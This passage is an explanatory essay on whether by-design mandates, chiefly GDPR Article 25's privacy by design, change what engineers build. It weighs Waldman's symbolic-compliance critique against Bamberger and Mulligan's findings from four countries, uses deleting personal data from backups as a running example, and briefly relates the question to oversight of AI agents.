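# Do by-design mandates shape what engineers build? Evidence from privacy by design and what it implies for oversight of AI agents

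## What a by-design mandate asks of engineers

A by-design mandate requires the makers of a system to build some value into it from the start, but lets them choose how. Privacy is the best-studied case. Since May 2018, Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has required organisations to design data protection into the way they handle personal data. The article builds on privacy by design, an older and looser idea that privacy should be part of a system from the beginning and works badly when added later.

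Whether by-design mandates change what engineers build now matters beyond privacy, because legislators also demand oversight by design, which requires developers to build systems that people can understand, monitor, override and stop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act imposes such a duty for high-risk uses of AI. These can involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems.

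Suppose a user of a health app asks the company to delete her account. A developer removes her records from the live database, but the backups still hold full copies. In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave this task, among others, to 30 professional software developers in a German laboratory. Twenty-five of them cleared the live database, but 27 failed to deal fully with the copies in the backups. Their previous task had been to repair the backup function, so they had good reason to know that the backups existed.

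Real organisations struggle with the same thing. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, and requires erasure "without undue delay". In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities, which enforce the GDPR, examined how organisations handle this right, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where these authorities work together, published the results in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no erasure procedure for them and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Some replied that they could not change part of a backup because it has to stay whole.

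There is a decent engineering reason for leaving backups alone. They protect people's data against ransomware and other accidents, and an editable backup does this less well. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup may be unwise. In that case the organisation should keep track of erasure requests and carry them out again on any system it restores. So an engineer has at least four designs to choose from: delete the person from every backup, overwrite her data with random characters, let backups expire quickly, or keep a list of erasures and rerun it after a restore. The GDPR does not pick one. (Horstmann and colleagues passed only solutions that deleted or anonymised the data in the backups, which is somewhat stricter than the regulators' own view.)

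### How privacy by design became law

Privacy technology came before the law. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum worked out methods for anonymous communication and untraceable payments. Until then, computer security had mostly defended a system's owner against outsiders and misbehaving users. According to *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (Dewitte, 2023), researchers who followed Chaum began to treat the owner's design choices as a source of risk to users. In 1995 the Dutch data protection authority and the research laboratory TNO wrote a report, requested by Ontario's privacy commissioner, that is often credited with the name "privacy-enhancing technologies". The report dealt only with ways to separate a person's identity from their use of a system. The term later came to cover any technical measure that reduces personal data or prevents needless processing of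 it without removing any of the system's functions.

By 2010, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, had concluded that few of these technologies had reached the market. The EDPS's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) cites as explanations weak economic incentives, a lack of institutional support and too little demand from users. These are a large part of the case for a mandate, because privacy has to be required if buyers do not ask for it and sellers do not profit from it.

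Sources disagree about who coined "privacy by design." The EDPS names Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, while Dewitte points to a Canadian trademark whose owners claimed to have used the phrase since December 1998. Cavoukian did popularize it, with seven "foundational principles" published in 2009. Under these principles, designers should act before a privacy problem arises, make privacy the default, embed it in the architecture, keep full functionality, secure data until their destruction, stay open to independent verification, and respect the user. Most of these principles describe an attitude more than they give an instruction. The exception is the principle on defaults, under which a person's privacy should remain intact if she does nothing. Anyone can check a product against that.

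In October 2010 the world's data protection commissioners, meeting in Jerusalem, adopted a resolution that recognised privacy by design as an "essential component of fundamental privacy protection" and urged regulators to promote it in legislation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that also polices privacy, instead acted through a settlement with Google. In February 2010 Google had launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail that by default made public whom some users emailed most often. The settlement required Google to run a comprehensive privacy programme covering new products. In a 2012 report the FTC then made privacy by design one of three parts of its recommended framework for business, alongside simpler choices and greater transparency.

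European law already contained parts of the idea. The 1995 Data Protection Directive called for safeguards at the time of design, but only for security. A 1997 German law on online services went further and required people who designed or selected equipment to aim for as little personal data as possible, or none. According to Dewitte, this duty arguably did not depend on who controlled the data afterwards. When the EU set out to replace the directive, its data protection regulators asked for a similarly broad principle that would bind the designers and producers of technology as well as the organisations that use it. The European Commission took up the principle, but the extension to designers and producers was dropped during the legislative process. This omission still determines whom a regulator can hold to account.

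### Article 25, clause by clause

Article 25(1) places the duty on "the controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. It leaves out software producers and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf, as a cloud host does. The regulation's preamble says only that producers should be encouraged. If an engineer at a vendor writes the backup software for a hundred hospitals, the duty under Article 25 falls on the hospitals. The EDPS calls this a serious limitation. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023) points out that it can be softened a little, because a firm that processes data for others may itself have been a controller while it developed the product. Controllers must also choose processors that enable them to comply, which puts some commercial pressure on suppliers.

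The duty applies both when the controller determines the means of processing and during the processing itself. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) give the most detailed reading of this and the other clauses. Under the guidelines, the "means" range from a system's architecture to its layout, and the decision to buy software counts as a design decision. Systems older than the GDPR are not exempt. The EDPB concludes that if a controller cannot bring an old system into compliance, it cannot use that system for personal data. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that some supervisory authorities were willing to establish a breach before any processing had taken place, while others were reluctant.

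What the controller must put in place are "appropriate technical and organisational measures". The article names one example, pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes and keeps the key elsewhere. The EDPB reads the phrase to include anything from advanced technology to basic staff training, so a controller can meet some of its duty without touching a system. The measures have to implement the GDPR's data protection principles. Three of these matter most to engineers:

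- Data minimisation: process only the personal data that the purpose requires.
- Purpose limitation: do not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.
- Storage limitation: do not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

The remaining principles concern lawfulness, fairness and transparency, accuracy, security, and accountability, which means that the controller must be able to demonstrate its compliance.

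In choosing measures, the controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. The EDPB interprets all of these qualifiers strictly. Taking account of the state of the art means keeping up with the technology on the market, so a measure that was good enough at launch may later fall short. A controller may choose a cheaper measure that works equally well, but may not leave a principle unimplemented because of cost, which includes staff time. It must also assess risk case by case, even where it follows a recognised standard. On this reading, the qualifiers affect which safeguards a controller picks, but people must get adequate protection regardless. That is a demanding interpretation of a sentence that opens with the state of the art and the cost, and a company under deadline has a motive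 to read it more loosely.

The EDPB treats "effective" as the most important word. It infers that no specific measure is compulsory and that the controller must be able to show that the measures it chose maintain the principles. The controller may show this with indicators, such as error rates, the number of complaints or the time it takes to answer a request, or with expert assessment. It may instead explain why it judged its measures effective. This last option is lenient because a controller can write such an explanation without testing anything.

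Article 25(2) contains a separate, more concrete duty on defaults, which is the closest Article 25 comes to giving engineers a specification. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. Default settings also may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. The EDPB gives the example of a bookshop whose online order form makes every field mandatory. A customer who pays in advance need not supply a date of birth or phone number, and an e-book buyer need not give an address, so the shop makes two forms. A controller that installs somebody else's software must also switch off the functions for which it has no legal basis. Dewitte, perhaps rightly, regards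 all this as a restatement of data minimisation and purpose limitation, and adds that it does not force a controller to switch off processing that a purpose objectively requires.

Under Article 25(3), a controller may use an approved certification as part of its evidence of compliance. The maximum fine for breaching Article 25 is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This is half the maximum for breaching the data protection principles themselves.

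The guidelines are somewhat more specific about deletion than the text of Article 25. They recommend that controllers automate deletion, decide how long backups need to hold personal data, and test whether anyone can recover what they deleted. In one example, a membership organisation replaces manual deletion with automatic deletion across all its storage media at regular intervals. The EDPB stresses that these lists and examples are not binding. They also don't explain how to remove one person's data from an archive that has to stay intact, which is the hard part. More than five years later, the EDPB was still considering guidance on how controllers should handle erasure in backups. Critics hold that Article 25 as a whole is too vague to build from.

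### When a mandate shapes a decision, and where it gets lost

A mandate shapes a technical decision if engineers would have built the system differently without it. "Built" here includes buying a product, changing a setting and deciding not to collect some data. A company that lets its backups expire after 30 days to save money on storage may well comply with the law, but the law didn't shape that decision. If a company adds a paragraph about backups to its privacy notice but leaves the backups as they were, the system hasn't changed. But if a lawyer raises Article 25 during planning and the company therefore builds a routine that repeats old erasures after every restore, the mandate has shaped the system.

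The definition does not require the change to be a good one. One developer in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues responded to the deletion request by destroying every existing backup, which removed the user's data but also left everyone else unprotected against data loss.

It is also hard to define "without it" when several rules require similar things. Some scholars object that Article 25 only repeats the rest of the GDPR. Dewitte replies that it adds a requirement about timing, since Article 24, the general duty on controllers, requires appropriate measures but does not mention the design stage. For backups, though, the right to erasure would require a solution even if Article 25 did not exist. Most evidence cannot separate the effect of Article 25 from that of other articles, so the practical comparison is between systems built under the GDPR's combined duties and systems built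 without them. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of Article 25, because it includes changes that other articles may have caused.

Between the statute book and the running system, a mandate can disappear at four points.

| Where the mandate gets lost | What this looks like with backups | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows of it | The developer sees a deletion request as routine database work | Interviews and surveys; experiments in which only some developers receive a privacy instruction |
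| It never becomes a requirement | The company has a privacy policy, but no specification mentions backups | Interviews with privacy engineers, the specialists who turn privacy rules into technical requirements; internal documents |
| Nobody implements the requirement | The task is on the list, and the release goes out without it | Programming experiments; code reviews; enforcement decisions that describe a system in detail |
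| Nobody checks the running system | The deletion routine breaks after an upgrade, and the old copies pile up | Audits; measurements of live websites and apps; inspections by regulators |

A mandate need not pass through all four in order. If a vendor sells backup software with selective deletion built in, engineers who have never heard of Article 25 may still comply with it.

It can also be hard to tell where the loss occurred. In interviews after the programming tasks, ten of the developers whom Horstmann and colleagues studied said that the data in the backups had to be deleted too, but only two of them had done so. Ignorance does not seem to explain why the other eight left the data in place, though some of them may have thought of the backups only when the interviewers asked about the privacy issues in each task.

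Each kind of evidence has a limitation of this sort. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of an instruction, but it leaves out product managers and legal departments. Enforcement decisions tend to begin with a complaint or a breach, so they over-represent failure. Measurements of live systems show what a website does but not why. A site without trackers may be obeying the law, or it may have no advertising to sell. The authorities' inquiry into erasure relied largely on controllers' questionnaire answers, so it is better evidence of whether a procedure for backups existed than of whether anyone's data was actually deleted from them.

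## The view that mandates turn into paperwork

The most pessimistic view of by-design mandates is that companies respond by writing policies, appointing officers and completing assessments, while their products stay much as they were. Ari Waldman, an American law professor and sociologist, has argued this about privacy law in two articles and a book. He writes in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections." Such symbolic compliance signals obedience to a law without changing what anyone builds.

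Waldman thinks many privacy staff chose the work because they believe in privacy, and he does not accuse them of cheating. He blames the way organisations interpret a vague law, and the regulators who then accept that interpretation.

### How a vague law becomes a set of symbols

The theory comes from Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society who studied employment discrimination in the United States. In *Working Law* (2016), she asked why so much racial and sexual inequality at work had survived fifty years of civil rights law. In Waldman's summary, her answer was that courts and the federal equal-employment agency had come to accept companies' internal structures as evidence of compliance, even when those companies still failed to hire or promote minorities. Edelman called the process "legal endogeneity", because the organisations subject to a law end up defining what it means.

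The argument starts with an ambiguous statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination without defining it. In 1986 the Supreme Court suggested that a good grievance procedure could help shield an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998 it made this a formal defence. Employers now had a fairly clear way to show that they had tried to meet a vague goal.

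Next, the company's human resources staff and lawyers decide what the law means in practice. They work for the employer, so they tend to treat the law as a risk of lawsuits. To reduce that risk, they write anti-discrimination policies, hire diversity officers and set up internal hearings, and they copy good ideas from colleagues elsewhere. These structures can do good, but a company can also write a policy it never enforces, or hire a diversity officer and give her no power.

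People then apply the law through these structures, a step Edelman called managerialisation. An employee with a complaint goes to the diversity officer before a judge, and the people who designed the procedure decide whether she has a case. Some employees give up at this point. If one sues, the company's lawyers cite the procedure, and the argument in court shifts to whether it was adequate, rather than what happened to her.

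The last step happens in the courts, where judges at first only mention a company's structures, later treat them as relevant, and finally accept their mere existence as enough to show compliance. Edelman calls these stages "reference, relevance, and deference". Deference matters to the theory because without it, a company with an empty policy would eventually lose in court and then have a reason to change.

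### The same steps in privacy law

Waldman finds in the GDPR the conditions for a mandate to start turning into paperwork. Article 25 is vague, and the official guidance he quotes, a 2014 opinion on internet-connected devices, adds little, though the EDPB's later guidelines on Article 25 are much more specific. The GDPR also requires a lot of process, including records of processing, impact assessments for high-risk uses and, in many organisations, a data protection officer. Any of these can lead to changes in a product or exist only on paper.

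Privacy staff also reframe the law, as Edelman would predict. In the GDPR, "risk" means risk to the people whose data a company holds. The few privacy professionals and lawyers Waldman asked about this all knew it. Yet a deputy general counsel said that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt more with fines, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Eleven of 13 compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us."

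Applied to backups, the theory roughly predicts that a company will adopt a retention policy, have its data protection officer sign an assessment that mentions the policy, and file both. Nobody will restore a backup to check whether a deleted customer's data reappears, and the company will send the file to any regulator who asks.

The evidence that regulators defer to such files is weaker than the evidence that companies produce them. Waldman's best example is Google's settlement with the FTC over Buzz, which required an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme every two years. The first assessment, in the redacted version that Waldman read, closely followed the wording of the FTC's order in finding that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. The evidence it cited was Google's own answers to the assessor's questions, which are a weak basis for an outside check.

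A weaker example is the privacy seal, a badge that TRUSTe sold to websites whose privacy policies met its standards. Waldman counts the FTC's mention of such a seal in a case against the retailer Toysmart as deference. But the FTC was suing Toysmart, so the seal hardly protected the retailer, and the agency later sued TRUSTe for skipping annual recertifications it had promised. In Edelman's terms, this looks like reference, or perhaps relevance, rather than deference. Waldman concedes that the process in privacy law is incomplete and that it was too early to assess it fully.

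### What Waldman found inside companies

The earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018), draws on interviews conducted over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. Waldman interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and designers, and based the article on a subset who had worked for high-tech companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook. He also interviewed 14 lawyers from private firms. Other researchers had already interviewed chief privacy officers, who described ambitious programmes, and Waldman wanted to know how much of those programmes reached the people who design products.

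The interviewees said that little privacy guidance reached them. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many had never come across the checklists and assessments that were supposed to guide them. When a privacy question arose, engineers usually settled it among themselves, using what one called "our best intuition". In start-ups, other work often took priority. A programmer who had a thousand things to do said of privacy, "It wasn't essential to our success, so it didn't get done."

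Lawyers mostly waited to be asked. Several in-house lawyers said they let designers come to them, and a lawyer at an outside firm said nothing could be done unless somebody raised the issue. Few of the outside lawyers spoke to a client's engineers, even when they rewrote its privacy policy. This arrangement works only if engineers can recognise a legal question. A developer who regards a deletion request as routine database work has no reason to consult a lawyer.

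Interviewees also reduced privacy to something easier to deliver. One version was notice and consent, which means telling users what happens to their data and letting them choose. Almost every lawyer defined privacy this way, as did some engineers who had become managers. A former Facebook technologist thought of privacy as the choice between well-targeted advertisements and irrelevant ones. One lawyer said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them.

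The other version equated privacy with security. Nine technologists explicitly associated privacy with encryption, and an engineer reported that many colleagues believed "if I encrypt the data, it's private." Encryption protects data from outsiders, but it doesn't limit what the company itself collects, how long it keeps the data or what else it uses them for, which are the concerns of data minimisation, storage limitation and purpose limitation. For example, an encrypted backup can still hold a customer's records after she has asked the company to delete them.

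Waldman interviewed several former Google employees about the years from 2010 to 2016. Google's privacy team was supposed to work alongside designers, but the interviewees described something closer to a separate department that cleared products at the end and mainly checked whether anyone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead."

For most of that period Google was under the FTC's order. Yet Waldman writes that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at embedding privacy in design. These findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if Google's weak routine still did more than the start-ups' lack of one. The article does not compare the resulting products.

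In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman shifts the explanation from vague law towards management. The book draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys, internal documents and observation of design work. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports 125 interviews, and ZDNET, a technology news site, reports that Waldman was embedded in three unnamed companies. He describes executives who set the agenda for privacy teams, cut their budgets and isolate them from other departments. Engineers work in small teams on narrow problems and come to think of privacy as somebody else's job. Privacy staff spend their days on notices and checkboxes until these seem to be what the law requires.

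Waldman concludes that "all work, regardless of worker motivations and intentions" ends up serving the company's interest in data. This is the strongest form of the view, and it explains how companies can employ so many sincere privacy advocates and still build invasive products, which greed alone would not explain. It is also hard to test by interview, because if a committed privacy officer and a cynical one both serve the same end, nothing either says can count against the thesis. Waldman does name exceptions, including the Firefox browser and the Signal messaging app.

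### Could privacy by design have prevented the failures?

In *Privacy by Design* (2013), Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good examined ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook, including Buzz, and asked what the companies could have done differently. They concluded that known principles of engineering and interface design might have prevented all ten. In their view, the main obstacle was that business concerns often overshadowed privacy, more than any lack of design principles.

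This gives the pessimists some support, since it suggests that the companies did not fail because they lacked the techniques. But Rubinstein and Good chose cases that had already gone wrong and judged them in hindsight. They also asked what would have happened if engineers had applied the right principles, and a legal duty might not have made engineers apply them. They recommended clearer guidance from regulators, which assumes that companies would act on it.

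The Buzz case suggests that the wording of the duty matters. Google could have met a general instruction to consider privacy by writing a memo on why users' most frequent contacts could be public by default. The rule on default settings in Article 25(2) seems to forbid that default, and it is harder to satisfy with a document.

### Objections

Waldman's samples are small, and he does not present the technologists and lawyers in *Designing Without Privacy* as representative. About a third of the interviewees probably came to him through other interviewees, which tends to produce a sample of similar people. His description of the method does not give the size of the subset behind the article, so the nine who associated privacy with encryption cannot be expressed as a percentage. The interviews are good evidence that these habits existed, including at very large companies, but they cannot show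 how common the habits were.

Timing is a more serious problem. Waldman interviewed the technologists in the United States before the GDPR applied, and American law had no general equivalent of Article 25, so most of them were not responding to a by-design mandate. Their accounts are a useful baseline for what design looks like when privacy depends on company policy, sector-specific laws and the occasional FTC order, but they can't show that a mandate failed. The interviews for *Privacy Law's False Promise* ran from shortly before the GDPR applied to shortly after, when companies were bound to be busy with paperwork. The book's fieldwork probably extends further, but only into the GDPR's first years. Later interview studies bear more directly on how engineers work under the GDPR.

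Some scholars also dispute how vague the law is, or how empty the programmes are. Margot Kaminski, whom Waldman cites, argues that the GDPR's broad terms become clear when read with regulators' guidance. Waldman replies that companies settle on their own reading long before a court rules. Introducing an interview with Waldman on TeachPrivacy, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove agreed that privacy law and compliance have significant shortcomings but called many privacy programmes "generally a good thing".

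Paperwork may also come first and lead to changes in practice. A company cannot delete a customer's data everywhere until somebody has listed where it keeps them, and that list looks like bureaucracy until an engineer uses it. The threat of fines can get a privacy officer into meetings where products are decided. One chief privacy officer told Waldman that specific legal requirements would help, because the officer could then tell executives that the company had no choice. Researchers who conduct interviews at a single point in time cannot tell whether a company is in the early stages of such a change or will never get further.

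Privacy policies are a discouraging precedent, though. Websites began publishing them voluntarily in the 1990s to stave off regulation, and many laws now require them. Waldman cites one estimate that a user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every site she visited. Another study he cites found that more than half of Americans surveyed believed a company with a privacy policy did not share their information with anyone. After some two decades, having a policy had not come to mean protecting privacy, yet the policies still reassured people. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because a privacy policy only has to describe what a company does, whereas Article 25 requires measures that work.

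### What would refute it

Evidence against this view has to come from products, because the view already predicts more privacy officers, longer policies and more impact assessments. Waldman proposes that companies judge their managers by whether a new product collects as little data as possible, collects them for a single purpose and makes it easy for users to exercise their rights. Researchers could test his thesis with the same measures, comparing products before and after a mandate took effect, and companies under the mandate with similar ones outside it. If the companies under the mandate came to collect less data, delete them sooner or ship stricter defaults, and internal records linked those changes to the law, the claim that mandates generally end in paperwork would be false.

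Deference needs a separate test because it depends on what regulators do. The theory would be in doubt if supervisory authorities regularly examined the running system even when the documents were complete, and found a breach because the system did not match them. With backups, for example, an inspector would ask the company to restore one and then search it for people whose data the company had promised to erase.

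The result could also be mixed. Article 25 is fairly concrete about default settings but open-ended about architecture. If companies changed their default settings but not their architecture, Edelman's account would hold only for the open-ended part of the mandate.

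## The view that open-ended mandates change engineering practice

Waldman blames empty paperwork largely on vague law. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's *Privacy in Europe* (2013) also describes companies absorbed in formalities, but where the rules were most detailed. The companies that had done most to bring privacy into product development worked under broader duties, which their privacy staff had to interpret. If that pattern holds generally, the open-ended wording of Article 25 may be one of its strengths.

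### Privacy officers in four countries

Bamberger and Mulligan compared the United States with Germany, Spain and France. The three European countries all applied the 1995 Data Protection Directive, so differences between their companies had to come from national law, the regulators or something outside privacy law.

*Privacy on the Ground* (2015) draws on more than sixty interviews conducted between 2008 and 2012, most of which lasted around two hours. The research focused on the people in charge of privacy at large companies, whom academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists had named as leaders in the field. It also included interviews with regulators and outside lawyers, conversations with managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies, and a review of organisation charts and internal procedures. An earlier article, *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011),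 had reported on the American privacy officers, and the book added the United Kingdom.

The four countries fell into two pairs, which Bamberger and Mulligan describe roughly as follows.

| Country | Law and regulator | Pressure from others | Privacy inside leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the FTC applied to privacy through public statements and selective enforcement | Privacy and consumer advocates, and publicity about data breaches | A senior privacy officer, with trained staff in the business units |
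| Germany | A fuller statute that still needed interpretation, regulators who mostly advised, and a compulsory independent data protection officer | Works councils, which represent employees inside the company | Much the same as in the United States |
| Spain | Highly publicised penalties that stressed formal requirements | Unions and consumer groups, which companies thought were mainly after fines | Central staff, mostly lawyers, concerned with compliance |
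| France | Registration of databases, with increasingly detailed guidance on how to register | Little that was consistent | Uneven attention, with a focus on formal reporting |

In the American and German companies, the heads of business units were responsible for privacy in their own products, and specially trained employees in those units looked for problems during design. Suppose a developer there is planning the backups for a health app. A colleague in the same unit is responsible for asking what happens to deleted patient records when a backup is restored, and if the two disagree, they can take the question to an executive accountable for the answer. This would address the first two points at which a mandate can get lost, because someone knows about the duty and someone can turn it into a requirement.

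Bamberger and Mulligan connected this structure with privacy by design, which the European Commission had just proposed as law. Lawyers who review a system at the end can rarely tell a client to redesign it, even when they can see a different design would have been better.

In the interviews, German data protection officers said confidently that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible however hard they tried. A French officer who had worked in the other countries suggested that the Germans thought of compliance as a programme that a company runs, much like an ethics programme, while the others thought of it as satisfying every formality.

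### Why a vague duty could work better

The simplest argument for open-ended mandates is that regulators know less about a system than the people who run it. A hospital may need to keep backups for months, so it has to record each erasure and repeat it after restoring a backup. A small shop can let its backups expire after a week. A rule that required either design for everyone would suit the hospital or the shop badly, whereas an open-ended duty lets each choose a design that fits.

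Vague laws can also give privacy staff more power. When the law does not spell out what to do, executives need someone to tell them, and they tend to defer to that person. One American privacy officer recalled bosses who wanted "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means." By contrast, an executive with a list of registration requirements can send it to the legal department and give it no further thought.

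Detailed rules also tend to replace the goal they were meant to serve. Bamberger and Mulligan take this point from the sociologist Robert Merton, who called it the displacement of goals. A company that has to register its databases starts to treat completing the registration as the goal, whatever the databases contain. Bamberger and Mulligan also cite a 2009 review of the directive, in which the research institute RAND Europe warned that a focus on mandated processes could produce "paper regulatory compliance".

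Finally, an open-ended duty does not go out of date as easily as specific rules do. American interviewees complained that rules about notice and consent were little help with new products. A company can obey every such rule and still sell a connected device whose routine data transfers reveal where the user is or what medical treatment she needs. A duty to provide effective protection covers those transfers even if no legislator thought of them.

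Bamberger and Mulligan conclude that privacy practice in the United States and Germany changed "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity." They call the result managerialisation, which is also Edelman's term, and cite a book that Edelman co-edited for the idea that ambiguous mandates can make organisations pay more attention to the law because they have to work out what it means. The optimists and the pessimists are therefore describing much the same process. They disagree mainly about whether anyone outside the company has enough influence over how the company interprets the law.

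On the optimistic view, a broad duty needs active regulators and public pressure to change engineering practice. American privacy officers said they watched the FTC's speeches and cases to work out what it would expect next. Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches brought privacy to the attention of boards, insurers and business partners. German works councils passed on news of breaches elsewhere, and data protection officers had legally protected independence and direct access to the top of the company.

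German history suggests that a legal duty has little effect without public pressure. Germany has had a data protection law since 1977, but in 1999 one scholar still saw its regulators as torn between the roles of bureaucrat and ombudsman. The privacy practices of German companies interviewed around 2010 were only about as advanced as those of American companies, which had started some twenty years later. Interviewees in both countries attributed much of the recent change to publicity about privacy failures.

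### The legal case for acting before harm occurs

All these interviews took place before the GDPR. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), by Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, examines whether Article 25 legally adds anything to a broad duty. Bygrave traces the article to a belief that principles have more effect when they are built into a system's architecture. An access control can keep employees out of other people's files even if they have never read the rule against it, while a written rule depends on each employee's obedience. The control also works before any damage is done, whereas a court usually acts afterward.

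On this view, Article 25 makes the other duties in the GDPR effective. Michelakaki and Barros Vale quote a 2018 article in which Jasmontaite and colleagues write that the "entire weight of the GDPR" rests on it. That is somewhat overstated, but a right to erasure is little use if engineers didn't build the system to erase data.

Bygrave's best example is *I v Finland* (2008). A woman with HIV suspected that unauthorised people had read her records at a public hospital. Finnish law entitled her to compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the hospital's system kept no adequate log of who had opened a file, so she lacked the evidence to win. The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. It found that the state owed her "practical and effective protection to exclude any possibility of unauthorised access" from the start,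 and that a chance of compensation afterwards was not enough. The case strongly supports a preventive duty because the flaw that may have let people read her file also kept her from proving that they had.

Bygrave infers that protection by design is part of a state's human rights obligations, at least for the confidentiality of health data, and that it is probably also part of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If so, courts may have reason to read Article 25 strictly. He sees little reason to limit the principle to health data, though he admits that it is less certain to apply to other data.

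A preventive duty also lets a regulator step in while a design is still easy to change. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that some authorities, including the Belgian and Italian ones, are willing to act before any processing begins. Such an authority could object to a planned backup system because the system has no way to repeat old erasures. A company's exposure to regulatory action at the planning stage therefore depends partly on where it is.

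The GDPR rewards good design in a few other places. Regulators must consider a company's design measures when they set a fine. A company that has protected its data well may not have to notify each person affected by a breach, and safeguards such as encryption count in its favour if it wants to reuse data for a new purpose.

Bygrave himself considers these incentives few and indirect, and he doubted that Article 25 would have much influence on how systems are developed. He expected regulators to find it hard to impose stiff sanctions for breaching such a general duty, although Michelakaki and Barros Vale later judged from the decisions that the article was "capable of real bite". He also noted that bodies that write basic internet standards, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, can hardly count as controllers, so some of the most consequential design decisions fall outside the duty.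 He claimed only that Article 25 can make controllers keep privacy in mind when they define what a system has to do, and that it can start a conversation between regulators and engineers. This is still a version of the optimistic view, but it makes any change in engineering practice depend mostly on what comes of that conversation.

### How much the interviews can support

A privacy officer who reports that her programme works is assessing her own performance. The American officers also spent about half their time dealing with outsiders, such as government officials and advocates, so they had plenty of practice presenting their programmes well. But self-promotion doesn't explain the French and Spanish interviews, in which people in the same job said they could not fully comply. The internal documents and the talks with engineers also provided some check, although the article relies mainly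 on the privacy officers.

Selection is a bigger limitation. Bamberger and Mulligan state that they chose companies that others regard as leaders and did not intend their results to apply to companies in general. Their study is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary firm with one overworked privacy officer. But they looked for leaders in every country they studied, so selection alone cannot easily explain why the leaders in Spain differed from those in Germany. It might explain part of the difference if the leading companies came from different industries or if the experts in each country admired different things.

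With only four countries to compare, many explanations fit the pattern. American companies faced litigation and a strong advocacy movement, and German companies had works councils. German law was also more detailed than American law, and one of the features interviewees valued most was a specific rule requiring companies to appoint an independent officer. Perhaps legislators should specify who has power inside the company and leave the design of the system open. The interviews support this lesson at least as well as they support the claim that vague duties work better.

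Changes within a single country, such as Germany or France, are more informative because more of the background stays the same. Several French interviewees said that recent inspections, and the publicity about them, had led their companies to consider a stronger privacy function. Interviewees in both countries pointed to enforcement and publicity, not looser wording. The study is therefore better evidence that active regulators change practice than that ambiguous mandates do.

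The French officer's explanation of German confidence also raises a concern. A company that defines compliance as having a good programme can meet its own standard without examining its products, which is close to what Waldman means by symbolic compliance.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody compared the products. Privacy staff who sit near engineers may change a design, or they may attend more meetings without affecting it. Waldman argues that the designers' view of privacy is the one that ends up in the product, because they design it. He mentions Snapchat, the first version of Pokémon Go and Uber's app as products that seemed to neglect privacy.

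This conflict is smaller than it seems. Some of Waldman's interviewees worked at start-ups, which are unlikely to have a powerful privacy officer with staff in every business unit. He describes the earlier findings as "not yet fully realized" rather than wrong, and his observation that strong regulatory intervention went with better design fits Bamberger and Mulligan's account. Google is harder to reconcile with that account because it is a large American company under an FTC order.

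To confirm the optimistic view, researchers would need to trace a design choice to the mandate in companies not selected for excellence. They could draw a random sample from a business register and pick one decision that Article 25 ought to affect, such as whether restoring a backup also restores deleted customer records. They could then read specifications, task lists and meeting notes to find out who raised the problem and why. The best evidence would be that a company had a cheaper design ready and dropped it because of Article 25.

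Testing the claim about ambiguity would also require comparing open-ended duties with specific ones. The GDPR allows this comparison because it contains both the open-ended Article 25 and fairly specific record-keeping obligations. Suppose a company moves its backups from tape to a cloud service. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, Article 25 should lead the company to reconsider how erasure works on the new system, while the record-keeping duty should lead it to update its records.

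## The view that principles must first be translated into technical requirements

Waldman, Bamberger and Mulligan all ask what organisations do with a vague law. Many privacy engineers think a mandate succeeds or fails earlier, when someone tries to turn its principles into technical requirements. A programmer can't build "respect for user privacy" until somebody decides what the system must and must not do, precisely enough that a colleague could test it. If nobody does, a company with a sincere and powerful privacy officer may still ship an invasive product.

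### Why engineers start with data minimisation

In 2011 the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz examined Cavoukian's seven principles and found that nobody could implement them as written. Cavoukian explains several of them in terms of privacy by design itself, so an engineer who doesn't already know what the term means learns little. In a talk on this work, *Engineering Privacy by Design*, Diaz argued that engineers should begin with data minimisation.

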